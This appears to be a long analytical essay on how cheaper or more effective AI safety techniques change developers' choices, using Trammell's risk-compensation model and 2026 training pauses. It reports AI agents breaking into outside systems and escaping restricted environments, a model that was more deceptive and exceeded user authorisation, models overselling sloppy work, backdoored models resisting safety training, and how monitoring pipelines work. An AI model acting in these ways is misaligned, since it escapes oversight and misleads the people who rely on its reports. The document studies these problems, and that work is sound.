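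- If one developer is better at turning compute into performance, subsidising it is safer than subsidising the weaker one when *θ* is high, because a wider gap takes pressure off the leader. When *θ* is low and either developer can cause a disaster, the weaker one cuts corners as the gap widens, so subsidising the weaker one is safer.
- Subsidising a developer that thinks safety is hard to achieve, instead of one that thinks it is easy, is reliably safer only if their beliefs differ greatly and only the winner can cause a disaster.

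*Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, Jensen's plain-language summary of the work, concludes that changing prices is not an especially promising way to improve safety. Discounts for developers that pass a safety audit would probably work much better.

### The three kinds against the four senses

In the table, "settled" means that the answer follows from the definition of the kind of progress. The other answers depend on assumptions about developers or markets. Three of the five settled answers are about production, because each kind of progress is defined by how it changes the curve relating cost to safety, which leaves out what developers want and what their rivals do. The other two are about performance-enhancing safety, which by definition also makes the product more useful or profitable.

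| | Production | Aims | Safety spending | Rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost reduction | Settled: still substitutes, but each step of safety costs less performance | Depends on how far the developer is from its capability limit and which systems become safer | Depends on how much safety it already buys: spending rises if little, falls if most of what is available | Depends on the number of rivals, the prize and who is ahead |
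| Effectiveness gain | Settled that levels above the old ceiling become possible; what they cost in performance depends on the technique | Depends on whether the old ceiling was holding the developer back | Rises in the single-developer model; depends on the shape of the curve | Depends on the same things, and on whether rivals can get the technique |
| Performance-enhancing safety | Settled: complements until the product gains run out, then usually substitutes | Settled that the product improves; whether the developer also builds something riskier depends on its aims | Settled that a profit-seeking developer pays for the part that earns money; anything beyond that depends on what it has to lose | Rivals have a commercial reason to copy it; whether they then take more risk depends on the race |

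## Cost reductions: what a developer does when safety gets cheaper

A developer that saves money on safety can keep the money, spend it on more safety, or build something more capable. The single-developer model covered only the first two options, because the developer's system never changed. The economist Philip Trammell examines the third option in *notes on risk compensation*, an essay from May 2024. *Risk compensation* means taking more risk because something has become safer. It can cancel part or all of a safety gain, or leave the overall risk higher than before. Trammell wanted to know which of these to expect from a lab with no rivals.

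### A lab that chooses its capability

In Trammell's model the lab chooses *C*, which stands for how capable its AI system is and how widely the lab deploys it. Once deployed, the system either causes a catastrophe immediately or is safe. The probability that it is safe, which Trammell calls survival, is the safety level under another name:

$$P = e^{-C/S}$$

Capital *S* is the amount of safety work that people outside the lab have done. If the lab deploys nothing, *C* is 0 and survival is certain. If *C* is a tenth of *S*, the probability of survival is 0.90, and if *C* equals *S*, it is 0.37.

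Doubling *S* lets the lab deploy twice the capability with the same chance of survival. A rise in *S* is therefore a kind of cost reduction, because the more safety work others have done, the less capability the lab has to give up for a given level of safety.

After a catastrophe the lab gets 0. Otherwise it gets *C* + *k*. Trammell measures capability by its benefit to the lab, so each unit of *C* is worth exactly one. The number *k* says how much better life without AI is than a catastrophe, in the lab's opinion. A lab with *k* = 0 considers the two equally bad, and a lab with a negative *k* would rather risk everything than go without AI. On average the lab gets

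$$e^{-C/S}\,(C+k)$$

A small increase in *C* adds to what the lab gets if all goes well, but makes it less likely that all goes well. Differentiating with respect to *C* and setting the result to zero gives the point where the two balance:

$$1 - \frac{C+k}{S} = 0 \qquad\text{so}\qquad C = S - k$$

If *S* is smaller than *k*, the lab deploys nothing. Otherwise, putting *S* − *k* back into the formula for survival gives

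$$P = e^{-(S-k)/S} = e^{-1+k/S}$$

With *k* = 0, survival is 1/*e*, or about 0.37, however much safety work anyone does. The lab converts all of it into capability.

With a positive *k*, the probability of survival falls as *S* rises. For example, with *k* = 1 and *S* = 2, the lab chooses a capability of 1, and the probability of survival is 0.61. If outsiders double *S* to 4, the lab raises its capability to 3, and the probability drops to 0.47. It would have risen to 0.78 if the lab had kept its capability at 1. Trammell presumes that a positive *k* is the typical case, because most people would rather live without AI than die in a catastrophe.

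Safety work helps only when *k* is negative. At *k* = −1, survival rises from 0.22 when *S* is 2 to 0.30 when *S* is 5, but it never exceeds 0.37. The lab that benefits most from safety research is therefore also the most reckless one.

This happens because the lab weighs the proportional gain in payoff against the proportional loss in survival. One more unit of capability raises its payoff by a fraction 1/(*C* + *k*) and lowers survival by a fraction 1/*S*. When *S* doubles, that loss halves, so the lab adds capability until *C* + *k* has doubled too. If *k* is 0, capability doubles along with safety work, and their effects on survival cancel. If *k* is 1 and capability starts at 1, capability triples, because *C* + *k* must rise from 2 to 4.

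Safety work can backfire by making a dangerous technology just safe enough to be worth trying. While *S* is below *k*, the technology is so dangerous that the lab doesn't use it, and nobody dies. Similarly, aeroplanes that still crashed as often as the first prototypes would cause very few deaths, because hardly anyone would board them.

### Carrots and potatoes

Trammell compares the lab to a shopper who spends a fixed budget on carrots and potatoes. The government wants people to eat more carrots and pays for better farming methods, so that land which used to grow 1 carrot now grows 1.2. Carrots get cheaper, and the shopper will probably buy at least as many as before. Whether she buys more or fewer potatoes depends on her tastes. If she finds the two vegetables interchangeable, she buys carrots instead of potatoes. If she likes a certain ratio of one to the other in her stew, she spends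 some of the saving on potatoes. A shopper between these two cases might get satisfaction equal to the number of carrots times the number of potatoes. She spends half her budget on each at any price, so she buys the same number of potatoes when carrots get cheaper.

In the shopping example, capability corresponds to carrots and survival to potatoes. A lab with *k* = 0 has a payoff of *C* × *P*, so when capability gets cheaper, it behaves like the shopper in between and takes more capability while keeping survival the same. A lab with a positive *k* has a payoff of *C* × *P* + *k* × *P*, so it values survival even without any AI. This makes it more willing to trade one for the other, and when capability gets cheaper, it gives up some survival to get more capability.

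In this model, safety work lowers the price of capability rather than the price of survival, as one might expect, because doubling *S* doubles the capability available at every level of survival. Trammell concludes that a government should fund such work if it wants more capability, not more survival.

This result doesn't depend much on the exponential curve. If survival is 1 − (*C*/*S*)², it barely falls until capability is substantial. A lab with *k* = 0 then settles at a survival of two thirds, however much safety work others do. The same three cases follow from any curve on which survival depends only on the ratio of *C* to *S*.

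Trammell also gives an argument that applies to curves in general. A lab that deploys nothing has a survival probability of 1, so safety work can only raise survival at capability levels above zero. The improvement must therefore grow with capability over some range, and over that range safety work increases the lab's incentive to deploy more capability.

### The capability limit

In the model so far, the lab can always gain by adding capability. For real developers, at any given time there is a level beyond which more capability is impossible or costs more than it earns, and Trammell adds such a limit to the model. The table shows what happens with *k* = 1 and a limit of 9, using illustrative figures worked out from his formulas.

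| Safety work *S* | Capability the lab chooses | Survival | Lab's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.61 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 4 | 0.45 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 9 | 0.41 | 4.1 |
| 20 | 9 | 0.64 | 6.4 |
| 90 | 9 | 0.90 | 9.0 |

As *S* increases, survival falls and then rises. Up to *S* = 10, the lab turns each extra unit of safety work into a unit of capability. After that it has reached the limit, and further safety work only makes the system safer. But survival doesn't return to 0.61, its value at *S* = 2, until *S* reaches 18.

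As Trammell points out, the sharp turn at 10 is an artefact. Near the limit, one more unit of benefit requires an enormous increase in raw capability, which brings a correspondingly large risk. A real lab would therefore stop somewhat short of the limit and move closer as safety improved, so a little compensation would always remain.

Trammell expects compensation to be strongest where people are far from the limit, with heroin as his extreme example. People use heroin much less than alcohol, largely because it is so dangerous, and it kills fewer people. Trammell thinks that if heroin were exactly as safe as alcohol, it would eventually become more popular than alcohol is now and kill more people than alcohol does. This is a thought experiment rather than data, but it is hard to dismiss.

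The lab's average payoff rises in every row of the table, so the lab always benefits from the safety work, but other people may not. Suppose the public benefits from AI as much as the lab does but values life without it at 10 instead of 1. At *S* = 5 the public gets 0.45 × 14, or 6.3 on average, which is less than the 10 it would have had without AI. The public is better off with AI only once *S* passes 14.

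In a comment on the essay, one reader argued that lab leaders and outside safety researchers would accept very similar trade-offs between risk and capability, and that their real disagreement is about how dangerous the systems are. Trammell thought he could use those trade-offs to guess who belonged to which group much better than chance, but he accepted that differences in belief might matter more.

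### Mistakes and delays

A lab chooses its capability based on the safety it believes it has. Suppose *S* is 5 and the lab has chosen a capability of 4, which gives a survival probability of 0.45. If a new technique does nothing but the lab believes it doubles *S*, the lab raises capability to 9 and survival falls to 0.17. If the technique does double *S* but the lab doesn't realise it, capability stays at 4 and survival rises to 0.67.

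It follows, as suggested in the comments, that someone should tell developers when a safety measure has achieved much less than they think. Trammell adds that researchers should prefer work whose benefits developers underestimate. That advice only works up to a point, because a lab can't use a technique it has never heard of.

A lab takes time to notice that its systems have become safer and to change its plans. Until it does, the whole gain goes to safety, much as it would if the lab never noticed. Partly because of this delay, and partly because many activities are already near their limits, Trammell expects compensation to be incomplete in most cases. The delay also makes compensation hard to measure. A safety researcher who sees no acceleration in the month after publishing a paper has learned very little about the paper's effect a few years later.

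It also matters which systems become safer. Trammell recommends greatly reducing the risk of the moderately capable system a lab was going to deploy anyway, without doing the same for the powerful one it is holding back. In the earlier example, a technique that halved the risk of both systems made the company switch to the ambitious one. If the technique had halved only the modest system's risk, the company would have kept that system, and the risk it took would have fallen from 1 to 0.5 percent instead of rising to 20 percent.

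Trammell acknowledges a drawback to this advice. Developers already work hard on the safety of their next release, so outside help is more likely to crowd out their own work there than in research on systems that are years away.

### Whether developers are holding back

This applies only to a developer held back by safety worries. A second reader of the essay called this condition "meaningful restraint" and doubted that it held for AI. In 2024, the reader saw no sign that labs were giving up much they could otherwise achieve, and thought it plausible that they never would. A lab already going at full speed cannot respond to safety work by speeding up, so nothing offsets the benefit of that work.

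Safety work could do harm in the way the reader described. Perhaps every developer will be restrained one day, and earlier safety research will make them less worried and so less restrained. But in that world, a large part of the danger comes from any developer who thinks the risk is much smaller than the others do. Much technical safety research helps developers agree about the risk, which makes such outliers less likely.

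Trammell agreed that there was little restraint at the time, and said he didn't know whether compensation was a big effect for AI. He thought there was a good chance that this would change once developers could build systems with enormous benefits and large risks. Fear of the risks would then be holding them back from much larger gains, so compensation should be stronger.

In the model, the effect of doubling *S* depends heavily on how close a lab already is to the capability limit. A lab at *S* = 9.5 chooses a capability of 8.5, only half a unit below the limit. If others double *S*, the lab has almost no room to increase capability, and survival rises from 0.41 to 0.62. For the lab that began at *S* = 2, far from the limit, the same doubling lowered survival from 0.61 to 0.47.

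### The pauses of 2026

By the summer of 2026, at least two leading developers were holding back some of their AI work. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for doing tasks well, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company used the time to harden its research environments and extend its monitoring, at "great cost and delays" to its research.

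Separately, OpenAI found in early August that Astra, then unreleased, might be able to carry out serious cyberattacks by itself. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow the model's development until it had the right safeguards. The largest planned training run stayed on hold after the two weeks ended. It restarted on 28 August, once new safety and security requirements were in place, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

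In another pause in September, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI then set teams of AI agents to try to escape from its restricted environments. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed before resuming training on 1 October. The pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

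Anthropic also had incidents. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three in which Claude models got into real computer systems because a third party had misconfigured a test environment. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks and had resumed most of the training by the start of September. But in mid-August, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic said its most capable models would not need a pause as long as the safeguards in its 186-page report were in use.

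So the claim that nobody holds back is out of date. The pauses also look like risk compensation in reverse. The developers cut back when they discovered that their safeguards were worse than they had thought (in the model, a fall in perceived *S*), and they started again when the safeguards improved.

But the restarts don't show that better safety led to more danger. OpenAI had planned the large run before the pause, and the run had better protection when it went ahead than it would have had in July. Compared with the original plan, OpenAI seems to have gained some safety by delaying a few weeks.

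OpenAI also describes a standard that a model or training run must meet, whereas Trammell's lab weighs every gain in capability against every loss in survival. Suppose a developer insists on a survival of 0.99 and takes as much capability as that allows. In Trammell's formula, its capability can then be about *S*/100. If outsiders double *S*, the developer doubles its capability, and survival stays at 0.99 until the developer reaches its limit.

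A fixed standard therefore prevents the slide towards 0.37, but under it cheaper safety produces no extra safety. To get extra safety, the developer has to raise the standard as safety gets cheaper. OpenAI says it raised its requirements in August, asking for stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training.

It is hard to tell whether Astra raised or lowered the overall risk, because it behaves better than an earlier model in OpenAI's own tests but could do more damage if it misbehaved. OpenAI based the tests on the Hugging Face attack and included bait to break into the surrounding systems instead of doing the task. The earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, took the bait in 56 percent of tests without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. But Astra is also the first model to reach the level OpenAI calls Critical, meaning that with the right tools it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected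 systems and exploit them without step-by-step guidance.

A clearer example of capability held back is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to release in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that in internal tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and tended to go beyond what users had authorised. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that safety and alignment always involve a trade-off. In this case, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model had become better at finishing tasks instead of giving up early, but worse at asking permission along the way.

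OpenAI shelved the model in late September. It released another version, GPT-6.2 Astra, nearly two months later (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026). With a cheap way to keep a persistent agent within its limits, the company could probably have released the shelved model in October. In Trammell's terms, the technique would have lowered the price of carrots.

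We can't tell from these episodes how far below its limit a developer was. OpenAI's two training pauses add up to 25 days, or about 7 percent of a year, and applied only to its most advanced models. The large run was delayed for longer, and the company gave up a product launch when it shelved the model. The restraint was real, but it looks more like that of the lab half a unit below its limit than that of the lab with most of its capability still in reserve. If so, an improvement in safety techniques in 2026 would probably have kept most of its value.

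The motive for the pauses is also uncertain. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, as Axios pointed out, and they had just disclosed embarrassing security failures. A company that pauses to reassure investors and governments will resume once they are reassured. Better safeguards would shorten such a pause only to the extent that outsiders noticed and trusted them.

### What a cheaper safeguard frees up

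Anthropic has reduced the extra compute its jailbreak defences need and the number of harmless questions they wrongly refuse. The first version, from 2025, used 23.7 percent more compute and refused about 3,800 in every million harmless questions. The version described in 2026 uses about 1 percent more compute and refuses about 500. The comparison is rough, because the figures come from different models and the 2025 refusal figure counts only refusals added to those Claude was already making.

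With the old classifiers, serving 100 requests took as much compute as serving 123.7 without them. The new system can serve about 122 requests with the same compute. If Anthropic used the whole saving to take on more customers, this wider deployment would count as more *C* in Trammell's model.

This compensation would be only partial. Suppose the new system keeps the gain from checking questions and answers together, which more than halved successful attacks, and attacks grow in proportion to traffic. With 22 percent more requests and at most half the success rate, successful attacks would fall by at least 39 percent. Anthropic was already selling Claude with the expensive classifiers, so the cheaper ones weren't what made a riskier product possible.

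The monitoring that OpenAI extended in August is closer to being such an obstacle, because training can't go ahead without it. Detectors scan the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text, and pass anything worrying to slower automated investigators that use more compute. If staff can't rule out a serious breach within 30 minutes of an alert, they are expected to stop the activity. OpenAI now requires this monitoring for all reinforcement learning and testing with tools on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It estimates that the monitoring adds about 20 percent to the compute used by the workloads it covers, though the figure varies a lot between them.

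If research cut that overhead to 1 percent, OpenAI could do about 19 percent more training with the same compute, without relaxing any safety requirements. Much of that training is meant to make models more capable. OpenAI could also use some of the saved compute to monitor more closely. Before August, it concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and left out some training that used tools. With an overhead of 1 percent, it would have had little reason to leave any of that training out.

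## Effectiveness gains: raising the highest safety level anyone can reach

Cheaper monitoring lets a company watch more of its training, but it doesn't help with misbehaviour that the monitor can't recognise. Such failures limit the level of safety a developer can reach, however much it spends.

Some faults look similar but are only expensive to fix. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that stress-tests alignment, describes a case of each in his November 2025 essay *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*. Records of what today's models do can be so long that human reviewers need other models to help find the problems. The reviewers could still follow every step given enough time, so this is only a matter of cost. A system smarter than its reviewers may do things they can't follow, with faults too subtle for them to catch. Hiring more reviewers wouldn't help then, because none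 could reliably tell good behaviour from bad, and the developer would have no sound basis for training.

*How Hard a Problem is Alignment?*, a 2026 essay, compares alignment with older problems, using rough estimates that language models helped to produce. Making steam engines safe took 15,000 to 30,000 person-years of work, and rocketry up to the end of the Apollo Moon programme took about 3.5 million. The US government spent roughly $200 billion in today's money on Apollo alone.

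The essay uses P versus NP, the unsolved question of whether problems with easily checked answers are also easy to solve, as an example of a different kind of difficulty. Settling it might take 6,000 to 60,000 person-years, about as much as steam-engine safety. But a government can't get the answer by funding a huge program, as it did with the Moon landings, because the work probably needs a new way of thinking and few people can do it. A low safety ceiling would be the same kind of problem as P versus NP. The essay's guess is that alignment is harder than steam-engine safety and probably easier than Apollo.

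### A ceiling in the capability model

In Trammell's model of a lab that chooses how much capability to deploy, survival was *e*^(−*C*/*S*), so enough safety work could make any system as safe as anyone liked. A ceiling adds a risk that safety work of the existing kinds can't reduce. As an illustration, suppose that if the lab deploys anything at all, survival is

$$P = M\,e^{-C/S}$$

If it deploys nothing, survival is still 1. With *M* = 0.9, there is a one in ten chance that the system has a fault no technique can catch. On average the lab gets

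$$M\,e^{-C/S}\,(C+k)$$

from deploying, where *k* is again how much better the lab thinks life without AI is than a catastrophe. *M* multiplies the whole expression, so it has no effect on which *C* makes the expression largest. The lab still chooses *C* = *S* − *k*. Once it has decided to deploy, it doesn't offset a higher ceiling with more capability, and survival rises in proportion to *M*.

But *M* does affect whether the lab deploys. With the best choice of *C*, deploying gives it *MSe*^(−1+*k*/*S*), and holding back gives it *k*. So it deploys only if

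$$M > \frac{k}{S}\,e^{\,1-k/S}$$

With *k* = 1 and *S* = 5, the right-hand side is 0.2 × *e*^0.8, or 0.445.

| Ceiling *M* | Capability the lab chooses | Survival | Lab's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0.22 | 1.12 |
| 0.9 | 4 | 0.40 | 2.02 |
| 1.0 | 4 | 0.45 | 2.25 |

Raising the ceiling on safety from 0.4 to 0.5 lowers the probability of survival from 1 to 0.22, because the lab now thinks the technology is worth the risk. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.9 brings survival back to only 0.40. Trammell mentions an earlier paper that calls risk compensation in AI "the dangerous valley problem", a name that fits this drop. *Notes on risk compensation* gives a possible real example, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. RLHF makes models more reliable, so it may have made some labs comfortable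 releasing more capable ones.

How high the ceiling must be before a lab deploys depends on the lab's *k*. With *S* still at 5, a lab with *k* = 0.1 deploys at any ceiling above about 0.05, so an effectiveness gain almost always makes it safer. A lab with *k* = 3 doesn't deploy until the ceiling reaches about 0.9. An effectiveness gain is dangerous only when it leads a lab to deploy when it otherwise would have held back.

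Cheaper safety can tempt a lab to deploy in the same way. With a ceiling of 0.4 and *S* = 5, the lab in the table deploys nothing. If outsiders double *S* to 10, the fault that no technique catches remains just as likely, but the threshold falls to 0.25, so the lab deploys a capability of 9 and survival drops to 0.16.

The model assumes that the ceiling is the same for every system, but Hubinger's argument suggests that it falls as systems become more capable than their reviewers. Suppose the ceiling is 0.9 up to a capability of 3 and 0.3 beyond that. The lab with *k* = 1 and *S* = 5 then deploys a system with a capability of 3, and survival is 0.49. If research raises the ceiling above 3 to 0.9, the lab deploys a system with a capability of 4 instead, and survival falls to 0.40. So the lab does offset effectiveness gains that mainly help systems more capable than the one it would otherwise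 have deployed.

### If alignment is hard, and if it is easy

For a lab already at its capability limit, the value of each kind of progress depends on how high the ceiling is. The table uses the earlier limit of 9 and *S* = 20, with a ceiling of 0.4 if alignment is hard and 0.99 if it is easy.

| | Survival now | After doubling *S* | After halving the ceiling's distance from 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
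| Hard (*M* = 0.4) | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.45 |
| Easy (*M* = 0.99) | 0.63 | 0.79 | 0.63 |

If alignment is hard, making existing techniques cheaper can never raise the probability of survival above 0.4. Cost is the obstacle when alignment is easy, because existing techniques are then already good enough.

Hubinger argues for the hard view, though he thinks current models are pretty well aligned. The misaligned models found so far were easy to catch because they wrote down their bad reasoning and misbehaved in staged scenarios. He is worried about rewarding models for success at long real-world tasks, such as running a company. Such tasks favour gathering resources and influence, so this training could produce a system that has its own goals and behaves well in training to keep them. Training based on results would then have nothing to correct, because the results would be good. In early 2024 he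 put the chance of this becoming a catastrophic problem at 20 to 25 percent. He still considers it the most worrying route to misalignment, and says developers haven't yet done enough of this training to know whether the problem will arise.

Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who used to work at Redwood Research, defends the opposite view in *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?*, also from November 2025. He argues that "the tools we have now will probably suffice". In one experiment he cites, a model playing a stock trader made an illegal trade under pressure from its managers, but it almost never made such trades when its instructions strongly discouraged them. In another, researchers trained a model against a lie detector that reads its internal activity, and the share of lies fell from 25 to 5 percent without any updates to the detector. He expects each aligned model to help supervise its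 successor. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that he quit his safety job in December because he saw no point in more speculative alignment work.

The trading example is weaker evidence about the highest safety level anyone can reach than it looks. It shows that a model obeys a clear instruction when people can check whether it obeyed, and Hubinger already grants that faults of this kind can be fixed.

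In *Alignment is not solved*, from January 2026, Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, is optimistic but concedes much of Hubinger's case. His team added training data to stop models from harming people, for example by blackmailing them, while working on their own. In tests, the rate of such behaviour fell to essentially zero with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and stayed there. But he says this is alignment "on easy mode", because people can still read and understand what models produce. Much of Anthropic's oversight research in 2025 focused on hard tasks with no clear right answer, and it made little progress.

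Leike proposes getting past the ceiling by aligning a model that is only as good as human alignment researchers. People could still check its work, and it would then figure out how to align more powerful systems. Hubinger supports this plan but warns that aligning the automated researcher may require solving some of the hard problems, and that a race might leave it too little time. A reader of Leike's essay objected that human science corrects itself because different groups make different mistakes, whereas copies of one model would tend to make the same ones.

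Boaz Barak of OpenAI doesn't fit neatly into either camp. In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), he doubts that alignment lacks only one clever idea, and he wants methods that turn more computing power into better honesty, monitoring and obedience. If those methods existed, the remaining problem would be price. Until someone finds them, spending more will do little to raise the highest safety level anyone can reach, even though the obstacle isn't a deep mystery.

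Barak also has some evidence that the ceiling on safety isn't low yet. Alignment has kept improving even though people can no longer supervise models reliably and at scale. He attributes this partly to models not scheming much, which lets developers use them to monitor other models.

A model that scores well on tests for blackmail may still behave badly in ordinary work. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes models, mainly Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, that did sloppy work, oversold it and invented excuses for stopping early. After OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, Digital Trends reported that the company would look for the cause of the model's overreach while refining the underlying model. OpenAI later released another version, which suggests that the fault was fixable but expensive to fix, though outsiders can't rule out that the company accepted a lower standard.

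Whether a ceiling counts as low also depends on how much safety people demand. David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British government research agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50 percent to 5–8 percent, even with no further progress on alignment. Read loosely as a safety level, that is 0.92 to 0.95 with present techniques. The computer scientist Stuart Russell says companies need to make AI "millions of times safer" to match the risks people accept from nuclear reactors. Cutting a 5 percent risk by a factor of a million would leave a risk of 1 in 20 million. By that standard, even this optimistic ceiling may be far too low, and making today's techniques cheaper would leave most of the gap.

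### Techniques that fail together

A developer can stack several techniques and hope that one catches what another misses. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, give an example with ten techniques, each of which fails 10 percent of the time. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail at once is 1 in 10 billion. If they always fail together, the chance is 10 percent, the same as with one technique.

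Real techniques probably fall between these extremes. Suppose there is a 2 percent chance of a condition that defeats every technique, and the techniques otherwise fail independently. Ten techniques then give a safety level of 0.98, and so do twenty. The ceiling is one minus the chance of the shared failure. The curve *M*(1 − *e*^(−*ax*)) from the single-developer model can also describe this situation, if independent filters all work normally in a share *M* of cases and are all useless in the rest. Raising the ceiling therefore requires a technique that works where the others fail, even if it is less reliable overall.

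Dung and Mai looked for such techniques by comparing seven approaches to alignment with seven conditions under which an approach might fail. They reasoned from the literature and ran no experiments. One condition is that developers can't or won't pay the technique's safety tax. The other six are:

- AI capability becomes extreme or jumps suddenly.
- Models learn early in training to pretend to be aligned.
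- AI systems collude with each other against their overseers.
- Training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave in many other ways.
- Checking an answer is no easier than producing it.
- A model behaves well in training but carries the lesson over to new situations in a dangerous way.

The table counts how many of these six defeat each technique, according to the paper's own table.

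| Technique | How it works | Conditions that defeat it | Safety tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | People rate the model's answers | 5 | Low |
| AI feedback | Another AI rates them, following written principles | 6 | Low |
| Weak-to-strong training | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model | 6 | Low |
| Debate | Two AIs argue opposite sides and a person picks the winner | 5 | Unclear |
| Representation engineering | Researchers find and change internal patterns linked to traits such as dishonesty | 2 | Low to moderate |
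| Iterated amplification | A person splits a hard task into easy ones for weaker AIs, whose combined work trains a stronger AI | 1 | High |
| Scientist AI | A system explains and predicts but doesn't pursue goals | 0, with 2 unclear | High |

The cheap techniques at the top fail under the same conditions because they all adjust a model after the usual training on huge amounts of text and rely on someone being able to judge its answers. Scientist AI and iterated amplification avoid most of these failures because they work differently, but this also makes them expensive. Dung and Mai expect Scientist AI, which needs new training methods, to be much less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future. Iterated amplification needs a person to break down every task, so it stops working when tasks become too complicated for people to do this. A private lab that used either would risk falling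 behind, so Dung and Mai think publicly funded projects are better placed to try them.

The counts are rough. According to the paper's text, iterated amplification may be open to deception and collusion, but its table lists neither as a weakness. Counting also treats all conditions as equally likely and serious. Representation engineering has only two weaknesses, but one is early deception, which is close to what Hubinger fears most.

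A technique that raises the ceiling may at first limit capability too much for anyone to use it. Suppose the lab with *k* = 1 and *S* = 5 already has a technique with a ceiling of 0.8. It deploys a capability of 4, survival is 0.36, and its average payoff is 1.80. A new technique has a ceiling of 0.95 but only works up to a capability of 1. Using it would lower the lab's average payoff to 1.56, so the lab keeps the old technique and safety doesn't improve.

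Later research gets the new technique to work up to a capability of 2. The lab's payoff from using it is now 1.91, so it switches, and survival rises to 0.64. The effectiveness gain did not improve survival until a cost reduction followed. If the technique eventually works at a capability of 4, the lab raises capability to that level and survival falls to 0.43, which is still better than where it started. Anthropic's jailbreak defences went through the same two steps more quickly, first with a better classifier and then with a cheaper way to use it.

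Dung and Mai also see an opportunity in combining debate with representation engineering. Debate can expose a model that is pretending to be aligned, which representation engineering may miss, and representation engineering covers most of debate's weaknesses. In their table, only dangerous generalisation makes both techniques fail. However, they know of no demonstration of debate in a leading general-purpose model, and it is unclear whether the two techniques are compatible.

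### Seeing a ceiling before a disaster

Failures that nobody can detect limit how safe anyone can make AI, so it may seem impossible to learn where that limit is before a disaster happens. *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* warns that researchers might have trouble knowing whether they have reduced the risk from AI. Barak thinks that if models started scheming, even measuring their alignment would be hard, because they already know a good deal about their own situation.

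In the ceiling model, a mistake about *M* never changes how much capability a lab deploys, but it can change whether the lab deploys at all. If the true ceiling is 0.4 and the lab believes it is 0.5, the lab deploys and survival is 0.18. A lab far above the threshold would make the same choice with or without the mistake.

Nobody can measure *M* exactly, but researchers can show that existing techniques have a gap by finding one fault that none of them removes. Dung and Mai cite a 2024 experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues gave a model a backdoor, so that it misbehaved only when its prompt contained a certain trigger. RLHF, training on examples of good behaviour, and training against attacks failed to remove the backdoor, even in combination. The researchers had planted the fault themselves, so they knew it was still there, and nobody was harmed.

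Researchers also find warning signs by staging a situation and watching what the model does. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* describes how they give a model a goal and access to tools or sensitive information, then add a threat of shutdown or a chance to evade oversight. Many of the worrying cases of lying and sabotage come from such experiments.

Hubinger wants to use models with deliberately built-in faults, known as model organisms, to test training methods before anyone relies on them. Because researchers know what is wrong with such a model, they can tell whether a method fixed it. He suspects such tests will provide the best evidence available once systems are too clever for people to evaluate directly. But a fault that researchers know how to build may be easier to remove than one that arises on its own.

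Models may also notice that they are being tested and behave better than usual. Leike reports that Anthropic found and removed a set of training data that made Claude Opus 4.5 more aware of being tested. The model then became less aware of tests and less misaligned, whereas one would expect it to become more misaligned if it had been faking good behaviour. Hubinger expects later models to be better at faking, and hopes that researchers can look for deception in a model's internal activity, since a more capable model may not be any better at hiding what it is thinking.

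Even without knowing the highest safety level anyone can reach, developers can also argue in advance that a system is safe. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers present a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. One such argument is that the system isn't able to cause one. This argument works even for a badly aligned model, but only while the model is weak enough. It is hard to make for Astra, given OpenAI's own rating of that model's hacking abilities.

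## Performance-enhancing safety: techniques that also improve the product

Most safety techniques cost developers money, even after research has made them cheap, but a few bring money in. The best known is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It teaches a language model to refuse dangerous requests and to follow instructions, which customers pay for. Researchers still disagree about whether developing RLHF made the world safer.

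### How RLHF works

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) describe in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* how Anthropic trained an early assistant this way. Paid workers chatted with a model and at each turn chose the more helpful of two replies. In separate conversations they tried to provoke harmful replies, for example by asking for help with a bank robbery, and chose the more harmful of the two. The first batch of data contained about 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 for harmlessness.

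The researchers then trained a second model, the *preference model*, to predict these choices. It gives every reply a score *r*, and the difference between two scores gives the chance that a person would prefer reply A to reply B:

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Equal scores mean even odds, a lead of one point means 73 percent, and a lead of two means 88 percent.

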